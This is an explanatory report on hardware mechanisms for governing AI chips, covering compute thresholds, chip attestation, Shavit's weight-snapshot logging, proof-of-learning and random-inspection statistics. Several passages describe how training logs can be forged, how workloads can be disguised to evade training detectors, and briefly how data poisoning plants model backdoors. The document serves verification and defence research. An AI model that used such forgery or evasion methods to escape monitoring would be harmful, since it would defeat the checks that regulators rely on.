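# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for governing AI chips, and why they depend on knowing who owns the chips

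## What AI chips are and why rules might be enforced through them

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in AI chips, or in the low-level software and enclosures around them, that could report, prove or limit what the chips do. Researchers have proposed using them to enforce rules on who may have advanced chips and what anyone may train with them. Most exist only as designs, though they build on security features that some chips already have. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that network cards and switches could also carry such functions, and that some mechanisms might need only a software update.

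### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a data-centre processor specialised for training and running large neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps to improve the output. Training and running a network consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding large blocks of numbers, and an AI chip does many of these operations at once. The usual reference point is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. It has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes such chips from the consumer graphics cards in gaming computers, such as the RTX 4090, which exchange data with one another much more slowly.

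The speed of that exchange matters because no single chip can carry out a large training run. One chip has too little memory. The 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at two bytes each, fill 810 gigabytes, which is more than ten H100s can hold, and training needs further space for working data. An even bigger obstacle is that one chip would take too long. Developers therefore divide the network and its training data among thousands of chips, which must combine their results at each step before starting the next. With slow links, the chips would spend much of their time idle. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times the rate of the standard connector inside a server.

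Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format common in training, but a footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for networks in which many weights are zero. Without it the speed is half as great, or about 10^15 operations a second. Take a run of 10^25 FLOP, the size at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on a model's developer:

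- One H100 for one day: 10^15 operations a second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.
- The whole run: 10^25 ÷ (8.6 × 10^19) ≈ 116,000 chip-days.

One chip would need more than 300 years. Ten thousand chips would need about twelve days at full speed, or a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware and models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest run in its summary of findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 5.8 million H100 chip-days at full speed, or about five months on 100,000 chips running at 40% of full speed.

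### Why regulators look to compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for regulating AI through its hardware. An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody can take them back once they are published. A chip is a physical object, so while one company uses it another cannot. The paper also calls chips excludable, because whoever holds one can shut others out, in the last resort by unplugging it.

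Compute is also detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, and Epoch AI, which follows construction through satellite images and permits, puts the largest AI data centre it knows of at about 1.1 gigawatts. However, an observer detects only the building. Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and that most data centres run AI alongside other work. Even full knowledge of the site would not show whether a model being trained there was beneficial or criminal because, as Shavit points out, training either kind takes the same hardware and differs at most in code and data. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Evidence from the chip itself is attractive because it might distinguish such cases.

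Chips are easy to count, and each chip model has a published speed, but the compute used in a training run is much harder to measure from outside. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 AI models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believed used less but could not rule out. Where developers disclosed too little, it estimated training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to track trends, but not to establish that a company has crossed a legal threshold.

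Lastly, only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could enforce a rule at a small number of places. The rule could also be narrow, without covering phones and laptops, because high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the engineering behind these proposals, collects many of the serious objections to them. Algorithms improve, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year. A developer can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model that stays under the threshold, although a rule on training runs rather than released models would still cover the teacher. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections,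 with no single large site to find. Whoever controls a system that can monitor and restrict computing could also abuse it, a danger Sastry and colleagues discuss at length.

The technical objections limit chip-based rules more than they defeat them. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the largest runs still need very large numbers of chips. But Shavit acknowledges that unmonitored older chips and consumer cards together set a minimum size below which nobody could reliably detect a training run.

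### The two kinds of rule

Export controls govern who may have chips. In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and it revised the restrictions a year later. These controls apply at the moment of sale, but whether they achieve their purpose depends on what happens afterwards. Ansari notes that they assume someone can check who is using a chip years later, notice when a buyer resells it through a third country, and stop a barred company from renting equivalent computing power over the internet. The controls themselves provide no way to do any of this.

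Training rules govern what people do with chips they lawfully hold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Shavit suggests finer rules, with limits that depend on whether the training data contains code for breaking into computers, how much of the training used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), or how the finished model scores on tests. Even for the simpler compute thresholds, Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them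 has built an independent technical means of checking those figures.

### How a chip can give evidence about itself

Nearly every proposal to fill that gap reuses a handful of ordinary tools from computer security.

**Firmware** is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Before any customer's program loads on an AI chip, firmware can set how fast the processor runs.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common formula, turns the 810 gigabytes of weights in the Llama model above into 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash, so a company can share a model's hash without revealing the model.

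**Signed firmware** carries a digital signature that the chip's maker creates with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The maker can design a chip to load only firmware with a valid signature. If an owner edits the code to switch off a usage counter, the chip will not load the edited firmware.

The **root of trust** is the part of a chip that holds its secret keys and that its other security checks rely on. In the H100, it depends on keys that Nvidia fuses into the processor during manufacture.

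In **remote attestation**, a chip sends a signed message to prove to someone elsewhere its identity and what firmware it is running. A regulator's server might send the chip a new random number. The chip would sign the number together with a hash of its firmware, and the server would check the signature against the public key on file for that chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

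The H100 has all of these features, which is why so many proposals start from it. But Nvidia designed the features for customers who rent chips and want to keep their data secret from others on the same machines. When chips are used to enforce rules, the suspect may be the chip's owner, who has the chip and can take it apart. O'Gara and colleagues treat this as a different threat, and Ansari notes that the existing protections do not cover physical attacks on the chip.

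### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by purpose. Seven monitor what people use compute for, six verify claims about compute, and seven enforce rules by preventing or penalising breaches. Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP without notice. A regulator could monitor compute use through a cloud company's billing records, which might show that one customer has used several million chip-days. It could verify the customer's declared total through an inspection. It could enforce the law through a licence that, on expiry, makes the chips run very slowly. A regulator that can do only some of these things may learn that something large is under way but be unable to check the explanation, or may check it but have no power to act.

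Ansari also grades each mechanism for feasibility, using a version of the technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate a design from 1 (an idea) to 9 (a proven product).

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (levels 7–9) | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records; on-site inspection; export controls |
| Near-term (levels 4–6) | Needs engineering, but no basic research | Chip registry; location checks by software; identity checks on cloud customers |
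| Requires R&D (levels 2–3) | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting FLOP on the chip; proof of how a model was trained; off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative (level 1) | A concept with no clear route to building it | Training runs that can start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

Some mechanisms span two grades. For example, attestation that builds on today's commercial features is near-term, but attestation that could withstand a hostile government requires R&D.

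Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms that would matter most to a treaty between rivals, such as FLOP counters, proof of training and hardware off-switches, are among the least mature. Such a treaty cannot rely on the goodwill of local cloud companies. A government regulating companies on its own territory, however, can manage with billing records, identity checks and reporting duties, most of which are available now. Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

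The grades are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and Ansari acknowledges that secret work by chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along. The mismatch also has an exception, since physical inspection is central to any treaty and could begin immediately. The registry, a list of chips and their holders, needs no scientific advance, so the table places it ahead of most of the devices that would depend on it.

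### Owner, operator and user

Anyone compiling such a list has to decide what it means to hold a chip. The owner has legal title to the chip, the operator runs the machine it sits in, and the user is the party whose computation it performs. For a gaming computer these are usually one person, but in the AI industry they are often separate companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using computing power equal to about 1.2 million H100s, with a plausible range from 840,000 to 1.7 million. A register that listed only owners would have shown almost none of that hardware under Anthropic's name.

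A chip's owner, operator and user can be three different companies. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a separate company buys the chips and SpaceX makes quarterly payments to use them. SpaceX also rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. If it rented out chips held under this kind of lease, the company that bought the chips would own them, SpaceX would operate them, and the customer would use them. The lenders also care where the chips go, because they worry that SpaceX might send their collateral into orbit, where they could not reclaim it.

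Different rules apply to different parties. A rule about training applies to the user, whose code and data determine what the chip computes. An inspector who wants to examine the chip has to go through the operator, who controls the building and the network. Export controls apply first to the buyer, but a company barred from buying chips can rent them abroad and get much of the same benefit without appearing as an owner.

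Attestation works only on chips that a regulator knows to query. If a company declares 10,000 chips and an inspector finds them all in order, the inspector still knows nothing about another 5,000 in an undeclared building, and a company that meant to break a training rule would use those. O'Gara and colleagues warn of this kind of selective reporting within a single cluster. Shavit proposes a design in which chips log traces of the training they take part in, and makes tracking the chip supply one of its three parts for the same reason. He acknowledges that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and that governments may be unable to find some of them.

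## How a chip could record the training it took part in

Shavit describes a Verifier, which checks whether a rule on training is being followed, and a Prover, which develops AI systems and has to show that it complies. The Verifier might be a national regulator and the Prover a company, or both might be governments that have signed a treaty. Shavit assumes that the Prover is willing to break the rule, but only if it can still appear compliant afterwards. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. This assumption makes verification easier, because the system only needs to make detection likely enough to deter cheating.

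A single rule could combine limits on compute, data, training method and test scores. For example, a developer who uses more than a set number of FLOP on reinforcement learning for coding might have to stop training before the model passes a certain test score. Depending on the rule, a developer might have to report a run, ask permission for it, or add safety measures to the resulting model.

Shavit's design has three parts. Firmware on each chip records occasional traces of whatever the chip is training. The Prover keeps records that explain where each trace came from. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that the Verifier knows which chips exist and can send inspectors to a random sample. A Prover who has broken the rule must then hand over a true record that reveals the breach, forge a record, or hide the chips.

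### Taking snapshots of the weights

In a large training run, each chip holds one piece of the network's weights, called a shard. The chip updates its shard after every training step, which means that its memory always holds a recent product of the training run. Shavit proposes to record it as follows:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. The chip sends a copy of its shard to the server's ordinary processor, which saves it in the Prover's own storage.
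3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard and writes it to permanent memory on the chip that only the firmware can change. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and waits for a receipt before it resumes work.
4. Later, an inspector reads the hash and asks the Prover for the shard that matches it.

The Prover has to keep the whole shard because comparing hashes can't show whether two sets of weights are nearly the same. If the Verifier repeated the training, tiny hardware differences would change the weights slightly, which would change the hash completely. The Verifier therefore uses the hash only to confirm that the shard is genuine, and then compares the shard with the result of a rerun.

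Snapshots have to be taken at random times, because a Prover who knew when the next one was due could load the weights of a harmless network just beforehand and put the real weights back afterwards. In Shavit's worked examples, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. The chips in a training run work in step, so a pause on one may hold up all the others. Ten thousand chips would take 1,000 snapshots a day in total, and if each snapshot stopped the whole cluster for one second, the run would lose slightly over 1% of its time. With 100,000 chips the loss would be about 12%, so a very large cluster would need less frequent snapshots or a way to take them without stopping.

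The Prover controls the machines and could try to install firmware that takes no snapshots. A chip that loads only signed firmware would prevent this, provided the maker signs only versions that keep the log. Nvidia has used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. However, signatures on old versions stay valid, and the maker may have signed many before it introduced logging. The chip also needs anti-rollback protection, which stops it from returning to an earlier version. A Prover might still delay the update until just before an inspection, so Shavit suggests that chips attest well in advance that they have installed it.

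All this assumes that the chipmaker is honest. If the Prover is a powerful government, it might persuade the chipmaker to sign firmware with a hidden way to switch off the log. An owner with enough skill could also attack the chip physically, which is why Shavit's system includes inspections as well as remote reports.

The firmware must also identify which part of the chip's memory to copy. The memory holds training data and intermediate results as well as weights, and different programs arrange them differently. Shavit offers two solutions. The chip could log the region that the Prover says contains the weights, along with a copy of the running program, and the Verifier could later check that claim against the program's source code. Alternatively, a server that the Verifier trusts could examine and sign each program before the chip will run it, much as Apple approves apps for the iPhone.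 Signing in advance is more reliable, but it would give an outside body a say over every program that a developer runs.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates snapshot logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away. It also suggests trying the method on existing chips, which are less secure but might still be secure enough for it to be useful.

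### Matching a snapshot to a training run

The Verifier cannot tell from a single shard what the rest of the network looked like, or even how many other shards there were. But a shard contains millions or billions of numbers, and the training run's data and settings determine them almost completely, so a different run has practically no chance of producing the same shard by accident.

The Prover must therefore supply a training transcript that leads to the snapshot. The transcript contains the training data in the order it was used, a series of checkpoints (copies of the whole network saved during training), and the settings, including the code and the random seed (the number from which the computer generates all its random choices). Provers would have to keep transcripts for small runs too, because a shard does not reveal the size of the run that produced it.

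To check transcripts routinely by repeating the training, a government would need as much compute as all the developers it audited. It would also need to see their data and code, which they would want to keep secret. Even then, the rerun would not match exactly, and the transcript might be a clever fake. In a crude fake, the developer would claim that the snapshot was the network's random starting point, before any training.

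Shavit builds on a cheaper method, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed for a different dispute. Suppose someone steals a model and claims to have trained it. The real owner can produce a log of the training, and the thief cannot easily make one up. A verifier checks the log by rerunning selected segments. For a segment of *k* steps, the verifier starts from the checkpoint W_i, trains on the data listed in the log, and arrives at new weights W′_{i+k}. The segment passes if these are close enough to the logged checkpoint W_{i+k}:

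‖W′_{i+k} − W_{i+k}‖₂ < ε

The left side is the straight-line distance between two long lists of numbers. The tolerance ε allows for hardware noise. To save compute, Jia and colleagues suggested rerunning the segments where the weights had moved furthest, because they expected a forged log to contain suspicious jumps.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge such logs. One attack, published in 2022, draws a straight line from a made-up starting point to the stolen weights and cuts it into steps so small that each falls within the tolerance. The forger also alters the listed data so that training on them barely moves the weights. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a careful choice of settings defeats this attack, but they also presented attacks that need less computation and work under a wide range of settings. They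 found that nobody understands hardware noise well enough to choose the best tolerance, and that a forger who knows how the verifier selects segments can steer the selection towards honest ones. Proving the method secure would also require knowing whether the path that training took can be inferred from a network's final weights, which is an open problem in learning theory.

Shavit needs more than Proof-of-Learning was meant to provide. The thief in the ownership dispute has only the finished model and wants to spend less than honest training would cost. Shavit's Prover did the training, knows the true transcript, and might be willing to pay twice the original cost to hide a forbidden run. Shavit calls this harder problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript.

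In a solution, the Prover would use a procedure R to train the model and report a transcript of the training, and the Verifier would use a procedure V to check the transcript. V must accept a true transcript with high probability. A transcript is a spoof if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than a set amount. The pair of procedures is *J-efficient* if V runs in at most time J. It is *F-hard* if no method that runs in less than time F can produce a spoof that V accepts with more than a set probability. The Verifier wants J to be small and F to be large enough to make forgery too expensive to attempt.

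Shavit defined this problem and left it open. Another difficulty is that the Verifier holds only one shard of the network, so a Prover might invent the rest. Shavit argues, without a proof, that this would hardly help. The invented layers would need a believable training history of their own, and at every step they would have to give the real shard exactly the inputs that explain how it changed.

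### Committing in advance and checking in secret

Some restrictions on how the Prover trains would make forgery harder. For example, the Verifier could require every run to start from weights that a known formula generates from a short seed. This would prevent a Prover from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before.

The Prover could also commit to its data and settings in advance by having the firmware log a hash of both at the start of training. The Prover would not yet know what the weights will be when a snapshot is taken, so it could not choose false data that would lead to them. Advance commitment does not work well for reinforcement learning, however, because the model generates much of its data during training. The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of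 its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

Shavit proposes protecting the developer's secrets with a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. A neutral body could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. The Prover first gives the Verifier only hashes of the settings, data and checkpoints. The Verifier uses this list to choose which segments to rerun and which data to examine. The Prover then loads the real files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the segments and compares the result with the shard the chip recorded.

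The Verifier learns only whether the transcript passed. The same cluster can then check whether the training followed the rule, for instance by testing the finished model or searching a sample of its training data for forbidden material. The cluster needs chips similar to those the Prover used, so Shavit suggests that each type of AI chip might need its own cluster. The Prover would also have to store checkpoints, which can take up terabytes each, until the Verifier had finished with them. Shavit thinks developers would accept a cost of 1% of their spending on training compute far more readily than 20%.

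### Later work on checking transcripts

Nobody has yet shown a solution that would work for the largest models against a determined government, but researchers have made parts of the problem much more manageable. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud made the first substantial attempt in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They asked only whether a model's trainer had declared the true training data. To check this, they combined reruns of selected segments of the training with two new ideas.

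One idea was to derive the random seed from the data. The trainer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes with a short number it chooses, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. If the trainer later changes even one character of the declared dataset, the seed changes, and the entire data order changes with it and no longer matches the checkpoints.

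The other idea uses the fact that a network briefly does better on examples it has just seen. For an item *d* and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure

memorisation = average error on unseen items − error on *d*

If the trainer really used the data, this value tends to peak at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained them. A made-up checkpoint shows no such peak. The test needs no retraining, and the Verifier can apply it to a 1% sample of every segment. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks would take 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any reruns.

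They tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps. When they joined two separate training runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the later model showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. In another test, they secretly added data to a single segment. The memorisation test could not detect this, because a Verifier cannot test for data it does not know about. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and a rerun exposed the difference. A trainer might hide the extra movement by leaving out some of the declared data, but then the model would not memorise the missing items.

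The method cannot catch a trainer who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments. That could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. *PoTS* (2025) uses a test of the network's final layer that makes such backdoors less effective, even when up to 10% of the training data contain triggers, but does not rule them out. Like Shavit's advance commitment, the seed fails for reinforcement learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out a related gap, which is how to prove that a developer did *not* use a particular dataset.

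Some newer designs fix weaknesses in Proof-of-Learning. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer commits to the full log before a random draw decides which segments to rerun, so a forger cannot influence the choice. The checker divides the error in each segment by the distance the weights moved during the rerun, so a forged log no longer passes just because its steps are tiny. The checker also sets the tolerance by rerunning parts of its own honest training run.

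#### Removing the noise

A tolerance always leaves a forger some room to cheat, so other researchers have tried to make reruns match exactly. The noise comes largely from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add many numbers at once, and different chip models add them in different orders.

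Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, had the trainer calculate at higher precision than needed and share a record of how it rounded. They got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, with models of up to 117 million weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, also fixed the order of every sum. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s in about a month. Anyone can repeat any step of that training on a single ordinary machine, even one with a different make of processor, and get exactly the same result, bit for bit. Because an auditor wouldn't have to allow for small differences, even one undeclared training example would show up when they repeated the step that used it.

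Ordinary optimised software would have trained the model about five times as fast on the same 48 chips. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce the gap, but it is far above the 20% that Shavit already thought hard to accept. *OVIG* (2026) likewise describes exact replay as difficult to use in training systems tuned for speed.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, report a much lower overhead. Their system adds a short fingerprint of the weights at every step to a signed chain in which each entry depends on the one before. It then replays a random 1% of the steps. Altering the weights between two steps breaks the chain, and a replay can expose a step that was itself falsified. If replays were the only safeguard, a trainer who falsified one step would escape detection 99% of the time, but one who falsified 460 steps would escape only 1% of the time (0.99^460 ≈ 0.01). For a model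 with 2.02 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It can also show that a given item was *not* in the training data, and it reliably detects added data, which Choi and colleagues' memorisation test does not.

However, Liu and Sharma built their system to make published research more trustworthy. It relies on a program with deliberately scrambled code that runs on the trainer's own computer, and they assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter this program. That may be reasonable for a research group that wants a place on a leaderboard, but not for a government with a strong intelligence service. For such a government, the signing would have to happen in protected hardware, as in Shavit's design. The models tested were also small. Llama 3.1-405B has 200 times as many weights as the largest of them. Both *OPEN-1B* and *Training Witnesses*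 covered only the initial training on a fixed body of text, with no reinforcement learning.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a further weakness of exact replay. A Prover could submit "training code" that overwrites the network with finished weights hidden in the "data", and a rerun would reproduce this perfectly. The Verifier would have to examine the code to notice that no learning had taken place. The paper also suggests making sure the Prover has no large amount of undeclared computing power with which to prepare such forgeries. Even the check on declared training therefore depends partly on knowing what other chips the Prover has.

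#### Mathematical proof instead of reruns

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In principle it could replace the trusted cluster, because the Prover could show that it had trained a model as declared while keeping everything on its own machines. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every step of training from proofs that establish only some property of it.

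Proofs of every step are still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, a run as long as the GPT-2 experiment would take six months to prove. The paper's own system proves only how well a finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For the operations measured, generating the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and checking it took less than half a second. Such a proof could be used to enforce a rule about test scores, but it cannot show how much compute or what data went into the model.

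### Chips and models that escape the log

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific simulations. Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to detect whether a chip was training a neural network, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. Shavit also wanted to exempt chips for teaching and small experiments, where compliance would cost too much. The system could then guarantee only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the Prover allowed the Verifier to monitor. Verifiers could press to monitor a larger share of chips over time, but in the meantime a Prover could run forbidden training on the exempt ones.

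Running a finished model is easier to handle than scientific work because the chip's memory contains weights that firmware can record in the usual way. For other workloads, Shavit suggests limiting the connections between exempt chips so that they cannot take part in large training runs, or finding a better way to recognise training.

Methods for recognizing training have improved considerably since then. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that one team distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy by measuring the electric current a chip draws, and that another reached 98% using data that chips already report about their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also tests its classifier against operators who try to evade detection. Operators could do this in many ways, such as running training alongside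 a declared task on the same chip, using the capacity that the task leaves free.

Another approach is to measure the power drawn by a whole building. When chips train together, their power use rises and falls regularly with each step. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published study of how often such a method would raise false alarms. By October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) had tested one on simulated data. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise also required about two to nearly four times as much compute to get an equally good model. If these results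 hold in real data centres, exempt chips would be a much smaller loophole than Shavit feared, although someone would still have to know where the building was and put a meter on it.

Evidence could also come from a cluster's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. But it explicitly excludes undeclared computing power from its scope.

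Some training would go unrecorded even if every AI chip kept a perfect log, because small runs need only a few consumer graphics cards. Shavit deliberately excludes these cards because monitoring them would mean watching people's personal computers. A small run can still produce a dangerous model, especially if it starts from a large one that somebody else has trained. The log also cannot stop a finished model from spreading. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on consumer hardware, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training it.

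## How many chips inspectors must check, and why they need a complete list

Shavit thinks remote reports from the chips might be enough to deter most developers, though perhaps not a government that can attack the chips physically. But most physical attacks damage the chip, and the damage is very hard to hide from an inspector who later examines the chip. Shavit also suggests tamper-evident packaging, which shows marks if someone interferes with it.

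### What an inspector does with a chip

The Verifier picks a chip at random from the chip-owner directory and asks the Prover for it by serial number. An inspector can travel to the data centre, which may be worthwhile if several of the chosen chips are there. The Prover can instead remove the storage drives and send the server containing the chip to a neutral site, which it may prefer if it does not want foreign inspectors in its data centre.

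The inspector then does three things:

1. Check the serial number, which makers often burn into the chip. A match confirms that this is the chip the Verifier picked. It also confirms that the Prover still has it and has not secretly sold it.
2. Read the log and copy the hashes of the weight snapshots. The Verifier later compares them with the training transcripts that the Prover has reported.
3. Look for signs of tampering, especially with the mechanism that makes the chip load only signed firmware.

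A Prover could refuse to produce the chip, but Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as auditors do when a company will not open its books.

Inspectors can leave most chips unchecked. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them, because a snapshot from any one leads to the transcript of the whole run. This holds even if the chips are in several data centres.

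### The number of inspections

Shavit's formula for the number of inspections uses these quantities:

- *H*: the size of the training run to catch, in FLOP
- *a*: the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day
- *T*: the length of the run in days
- *T_m*: the monitoring period, meaning the number of days after the end of a run within which the Verifier wants to catch it
- *C*: the number of chips the Prover owns
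- *f*: the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day
- *p*: the probability of detection that the Verifier wants
- *s*: the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, and the Verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, the projected requirement for a model with a trillion weights. The run lasts a year, the monitoring period is 30 days, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average.

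**Step 1.** The run needs at least H/(aT) chips. An H100 does about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so this comes to about 4,030 chips. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is one of them is H/(aTC), or 4.03%.

**Step 2.** The chip must also have taken a snapshot during the run. Snapshots come at random moments, so the chance that a chip takes none in T_m days is e^(−f·T_m). Here that is e^(−3), or 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of at least one. That chance only rises as the run goes on, because the hashes stay on the chip.

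**Step 3.** Multiplying the two gives the chance *q* that a single inspection finds evidence:

q = (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)) ≈ 0.0403 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0383

**Step 4.** The run lasts for T/T_m monitoring periods with *s* inspections in each. The chance that every inspection misses is (1 − q) raised to the power s·T/T_m, and the Verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and solving for *s* gives Shavit's result:

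s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (T_m ÷ T)

In the example, ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9617) is about 59, so the Verifier needs about 60 inspections a year, or five a month, for a company with 100,000 chips. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% takes only about 118 inspections a year.

The number of inspections depends on the share of the company's chips that the run uses. When the share is small, the yearly number is roughly 2.4 × C divided by the number of chips in the run. The excerpt below from Shavit's table shows how quickly that number changes with the size of the run. GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, and PaLM is one that Google published in 2022. A dash means that the owner has too few chips to finish the run in a year.

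| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, owner of 1,000 chips | Owner of 100,000 | Owner of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
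| Projected, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

(The caption in the paper gives T as 30 days, but the numbers come out only if the run lasts a year and the monitoring period is 30 days.)

Random inspection works well for detecting training runs that use a few per cent of the chip stock, but very badly for small runs. To catch a run the size of GPT-3 among ten million chips, inspectors would have to examine the equivalent of a quarter of them every year.

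The estimate is cautious because Shavit assumes that the Prover uses every chip at full speed, which real developers do not manage. At 40% of full speed, the trillion-weight run would need about 10,100 chips, and 23 inspections a year would be enough to catch it.

If a rule forbids training runs above H FLOP, only a snapshot taken after the first H FLOP is evidence of a violation, because the Prover could have stopped before then. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2H, and doubts that smaller violations matter much, since models improve slowly as compute increases. A Verifier who must catch every run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP could set the limit at half that size, but this would double the inspections to about 120.

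The more serious limitation is that the 90% is only the chance of finding a snapshot or a tampered chip. The Verifier must still check the Prover's transcript, and existing methods for checking it are not secure against a determined government. If a Prover could pass off a forged transcript half the time, a 90% chance of finding a snapshot would become a 45% chance of proving the violation.

### Stretching the run or spreading it out

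A Prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is less likely to hit one of those chips, but the Verifier has time for more inspections, and the two effects almost cancel out. In the example above, if the Prover uses a tenth of the chips for ten years, each inspection is a tenth as likely to find evidence, but there are ten times as many, so the chance of detection falls only from 90% to 89.6%. Shavit tried making runs up to a hundred times longer, starting with runs that used up to 20% of the Prover's chips, and found that the probability of detection never fell by as much as 5%.

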